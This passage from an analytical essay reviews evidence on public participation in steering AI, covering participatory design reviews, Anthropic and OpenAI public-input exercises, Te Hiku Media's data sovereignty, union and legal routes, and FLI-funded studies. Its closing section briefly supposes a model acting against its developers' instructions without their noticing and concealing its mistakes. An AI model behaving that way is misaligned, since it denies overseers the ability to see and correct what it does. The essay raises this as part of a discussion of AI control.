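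A lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because participants' contributions are hard to trace even in small projects. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) examined the documents of four AI projects for city planning and public space. In one of them, people in Montreal helped produce 3,350 prompts and more than 42,000 image annotations. Mushkani found that projects mostly describe participation in narrative form and rarely link specific contributions to specific changes in the system.

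Mushkani proposes a public ledger that would make these links and attach a repeatable test to each one. For example, if wheelchair users complained that a design tool never drew ramps, the developers would record the complaint, the fix and a test for ramps, and rerun the test on every new version. Leading companies could do the same for general-purpose models, which would show whether public contributions survive the next update.

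People rarely decide much, even in projects that set out to involve them. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) reviewed 80 papers that described designing AI with the people it would affect.

| What the people involved could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help set the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
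| Influence the model itself, such as its inputs or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero in the last row is partly due to how the researchers chose the papers. A group that decided against AI would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system, so the review would have missed it. The other rows are harder to explain this way. Project leaders also chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects.

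Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners involved, who mostly blamed limits on time and money. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, and that this was still better than nothing. Most of these projects built systems for a particular group of users, which should make participation easier than for a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

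### The participatory ceiling

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that participation in the largest models has a built-in limit, which they call the participatory ceiling. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other people adapt to particular tasks. The researchers looked at how companies and academics had involved outsiders in making such models, and placed each method on a scale with four levels: consulting people, including them in discussions, collaborating with them, and letting them own the process.

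Most methods ranked near the bottom. In the most common one, companies pay people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. These raters have no say in the company's goals. Companies also invite outside experts to search a model for dangerous weaknesses. They listen to these experts more than to the raters, but still decide for themselves what to fix. Several of the Democratic Inputs projects produced lists of public preferences without clear guidance on who should act on them.

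Suresh and colleagues give two causes. One is corporate control. A company answers to its shareholders, usually isn't liable for what others do with its model, and may fear that a community board would expose it to criticism. The other is that a foundation model is supposed to work for everyone, while people know most about their own circumstances. A teacher can say a great deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but she has much less to go on if a company asks whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions.

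The evidence for the ceiling is a hand-picked set of examples and an argument about incentives, so the ceiling is not a measured limit. Its two causes also differ in how permanent they are. Companies could remove one by binding themselves to follow public decisions, or governments could require them to. The other is that general questions are harder to answer than local ones, but voters regularly choose between parties on very general grounds, and few people conclude that elections are pointless.

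Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) add in *Participatory AI* that some foundation models cost more than a billion dollars to train, which no community process could realistically match. Communities probably won't train such models, then, but they might still influence them, because asking the public which rules a model should follow costs very little by comparison.

Both groups of researchers recommend working on the systems that people build on top of foundation models. Suresh and colleagues propose two layers. In the lower layer, called the subfloor, organisations in one field share data, rules and tests. For example, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents so that a tool for transcribing medical appointments works for everyone. In the upper layer, each hospital and its patients decide whether they want the tool.

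This describes quite well what Jacaranda and Penda already do, and it would let people steer many of the uses of AI. It has two weaknesses as a way to steer advanced AI. The owner of the foundation model can change the model without consulting anyone in the layers above, and people can bypass those layers. A pregnant woman in Nairobi with a smartphone can put her question to a general chatbot, and then Jacaranda's adaptations don't help her.

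### Public processes that changed a leading model

The clearest documented case comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In 2023 it asked a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. It kept the principles that most people agreed on, dropped divisive ones, and trained a research model on the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic then used one of the principles, which encourages respect for disability rights, to train a model it released to the public.

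A public process has changed a leading model at least once, by one clause that Anthropic selected. Anthropic might have added something similar anyway.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise on the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 difficult prompts, ranking four possible answers to every prompt. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and looked at where people and the model disagreed. Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest.

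People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, which OpenAI took as a sign that they largely support the Spec. That figure probably overstates their support, because earlier training on human preferences may have influenced the model's rankings. Participants also did not read the Spec, choose the prompts or see the final proposals. OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits and says it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec an evolving document, so changes the public influenced may not last.

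Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for how much power such exercises give participants. Two of them worked at Meta, and several work for organisations that promote public deliberation, so they have an interest in the idea. The scale is still useful because it distinguishes consulting people from being bound by what they decide.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company decides alone | Most decisions about AI models |
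| 1 | Gives advice that the company interprets as it likes | Anthropic's principles; Meta's forums on AI; OpenAI's survey |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the company vetoes it by a set procedure | None known |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | None known |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically under set conditions | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | None known |

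Ovadya and colleagues assign levels to the Anthropic and Meta examples themselves, and OpenAI's survey fits the description of level 1. The Oversight Board rules on social media posts, not AI models, and its members don't represent the public. Still, it is useful evidence that a technology company can bind itself to outsiders' decisions when it wants to.

Public input has changed some of the rules set by developers of advanced AI, but the companies choose the questions, interpret the answers and make the final decisions. The public is therefore far from steering the technology, though its input has had more demonstrable influence than any of the social projects has.

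### Owning a separate system

Some communities would rather build their own system than advise on someone else's. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software to transcribe its archive of Māori-language recordings. In 2018 it asked speakers to read phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people contributed roughly 300 hours of speech, which Te Hiku used to build its own speech recognition software. Te Hiku holds the data under a licence based on guardianship, which allows others to use the data only in ways that benefit Māori, and has refused to give the data to large technology companies.

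One reason for this caution is that people who help improve a company's model may gain very little from it. *Provocation* (Dalal, Hall and Johnson, 2024) describes a fictional Vietnamese activist, Thuy, who labels photographs of cultural objects for an image generator. She gets a single payment, and the company can then charge her neighbours for the improved product. Publishers can generate pictures of Vietnamese life instead of paying Vietnamese people to make them. The story is based on the researchers' experience of such projects.

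Te Hiku avoids this because it controls the data, the model and the decision to stop. Unlike most of the projects in earlier sections, it also began with people who already wanted the result. Other language groups have done something similar on a larger scale. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a project in which contributors, many without formal training, built machine translation for more than 30 African languages.

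This approach is a weak way to steer advanced AI because the leading companies can ignore it. When OpenAI released its speech recogniser in 2022, Whisper could already transcribe some te reo Māori, because OpenAI had trained it partly on Māori speech from the internet. Te Hiku's staff objected publicly, but OpenAI had needed neither their data nor their consent, so their licence gave them no influence over the company. Te Hiku shows that a community can have AI on its own terms, and that may well matter more to Te Hiku's listeners than influencing OpenAI.

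### Small grants, or weak participation

One reply to the discouraging evidence is that nobody has tried participation properly, because most grants are small and academic teams have to publish quickly. Some researchers argue that participation needs investment on the scale that commercial AI has had. On this view, the discouraging results reflect the small grants and don't show that participation itself fails.

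The reply is convincing about whether projects last and help people. Jacaranda's engineers and nurses cost money, and other charities could hire their own if they had more funding. Funding can also help people take part in building large models. Seger and colleagues describe BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, which more than 1,000 volunteers developed over a year with French government funding.

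The evidence is much less convincing on whether developers change course in response to public participation. OpenAI could easily afford to survey a million people instead of 1,000, but it would still be free to reject what they said. The public's lack of authority over the company's decisions limits its influence at that point, and a bigger grant would not change that.

### Steering by law and refusal

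Authority can also come from outside an organization, as when a lawsuit brought back Flint's lead-pipe model. Seger's version of the claim relies mainly on this outside authority, so the small number of binding public processes inside companies is little evidence for or against it.

Participation can take the form of refusal. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, points out that large technology companies did not invite unions to help shape systems like ChatGPT, and that the threat from AI contributed to the strikes by Hollywood writers and actors. The contract that ended the writers' strike says that studios can't require writers to use AI. This gave writers a say in how their employers use AI models, though they had none in how the models were trained. Suresh and colleagues suggest that journalists could go further by licensing their work collectively. AI companies want that text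 for training, so a union that controlled it could set conditions.

Gautam (2024) argues in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* that people who design technology with communities should encourage refusal by offering solutions without AI from the start. The rangers who wanted better shoes would have benefited from this approach. A contributor to FLI's series on religion and AI similarly wants individuals and communities to remain able to say no.

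People can also participate through legislation. In 2026, Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletters reported that Illinois had passed what FLI called America's strongest AI safety bill, and covered a proposed moratorium on data centres. New York also has a new AI safety law. Laws can bind companies, which surveys can't, and ordinary voters can influence legislation without building anything.

But law doesn't guarantee good results either, because elected politicians can choose badly, as Flint's mayor did. Governments can also be undemocratic, and Ovadya and colleagues argue that governments are often too slow and too far from the technical details to govern AI alone. Law probably has the best chance of changing what the leading companies do, but whether those changes are beneficial depends on the quality of the politics.

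Hoffman's own example supports this. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the car industry resisted seat belts until others insisted on them. By then, decades of wide use had revealed the danger without persuading manufacturers to fix it. Hoffman accepts this and favours regulation that responds to harms as they appear. His position is therefore closer to Seger's than his remarks about the market suggest, such as his comment to Fortune (2025) that it can broadly choose which products succeed.

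### If the obstacles are not technical

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) draws a different lesson from projects like these, about whether the world needs stronger models. In 2024, its *Call for proposals evaluating the impact of AI* invited researchers to study how AI had affected poverty, health, energy and climate change. FLI argues that companies justify the race to build more powerful systems partly by promising that AI will end poverty and cure diseases. If today's models could already do much of this work, it would make sense to apply them. If the main obstacles are poor coordination or other social problems, funders should spend their money on those instead.

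The call leaves these questions open, but they suggest that if stronger models aren't what people need, the promised benefits are a poor reason to accept the risks of building them. FLI campaigns against those risks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received more than 100 proposals, most of them from the Global South, and awarded $15,000 each to ten researchers or teams. It has published eight of the resulting papers, on subjects including maternal mortality, heat, climate education and the Colombian labour market. FLI staff write that the collection shows the most important AI projects lack recognition and funding.

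Adan's *Scaling AI Solutions for Poverty Reduction*, the paper most relevant to the argument, examines 60 projects from 2010 to 2020, 15 each in farming, health, education and finance. Adan concludes that fitting a tool to local conditions mattered more than technical sophistication. One example is an app that used ordinary text messages to tell Indian farmers when to sow, which Adan credits with raising yields by 30%.

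This agrees with what happened in the seven cases, but it adds less support than one might expect from the number 60. Adan included only projects with at least a year of documented use and some measurement of impact, so, like other collections of case studies, the sample leaves out most failures. Some of the examples are also odd. M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service, succeeded as a payment system, not as an AI project. Babyl appears as a model partnership with a ten-year government agreement, although it closed the year before Adan finished the paper.

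The seven cases give FLI's premise better support. The Los Angeles algorithm stopped for lack of staff, and Penda's officers often didn't act on good warnings. A stronger model would not have solved either problem.

There are three reasons to stop short of FLI's conclusion. First, projects have benefited from general progress. Jacaranda could answer mothers' questions in Swahili only after Meta and Google released capable models that it could adapt. Second, more capable systems might remove some obstacles that look social. A lack of engineers is one of the most common reasons that projects end, and a charity would need fewer of them if AI could reliably monitor, repair and retrain its software. Third, people choose projects that existing technology can handle, so past projects are weak evidence about problems that need new science, such as curing a cancer, where a stronger model might be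 what is missing.

Hoffman makes the opposing case, that delay does harm. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he could foresee a medical assistant on every smartphone, better than the average family doctor and costing under $5 an hour, and that people would suffer needlessly until it arrived. Slowing down would prolong that suffering if the quality of the model is what holds the assistant back, but faster development would not bring the benefit much sooner if the obstacle is a lack of clinics, medicines and trust. The trial at Penda's clinics, where better treatment plans brought no clear gain in health, suggests that such shortages matter a good deal, at least in primary care.

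### Good uses and control

Directing AI to good uses is also a different task from keeping very capable systems under control. A model could answer pregnant women's questions perfectly and still help somebody make a weapon, or act against its developers' instructions without them noticing. None of the seven projects tested this kind of control, because their systems ranked, sorted, forecast or gave advice, and people could switch them off.

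Wider participation can even make control harder. Seger and colleagues give the example of drug-discovery AI, which few people need but others could easily repurpose to find new toxins. They also describe how Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, and it leaked to the public a week later. Once people have copies of a model, no one can recall them. For the same reason, Hoffman, who supports open-source software in general, opposes the free release of the most capable models, and mentions anthrax.

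Iterative deployment also works less well for keeping AI under control, because it depends on mistakes being visible and survivable, as most car crashes are. Users could not usefully report mistakes that a system concealed or that nobody could reverse.

Public surveys can also miss dangers that nobody could see in a single AI answer, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI rejected or postponed some of the changes people wanted partly because of such dangers. This is reasonable, but it also gives a company an easy way to overrule the public.

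The public still has a role in controlling advanced AI, because how much risk to accept is not a technical question. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for public decisions is strongest where a company's choice places serious burdens on other people who can't opt out. One of their examples is the safety standards a model must meet before release. The Collective Intelligence Project's first assembly with OpenAI, in June 2023, asked Americans which AI risks worried them most. Andresen wrote that the answers would inform OpenAI's tests and its criteria for releasing models. No leading company seems to have given participants in a public process a binding vote on a release.
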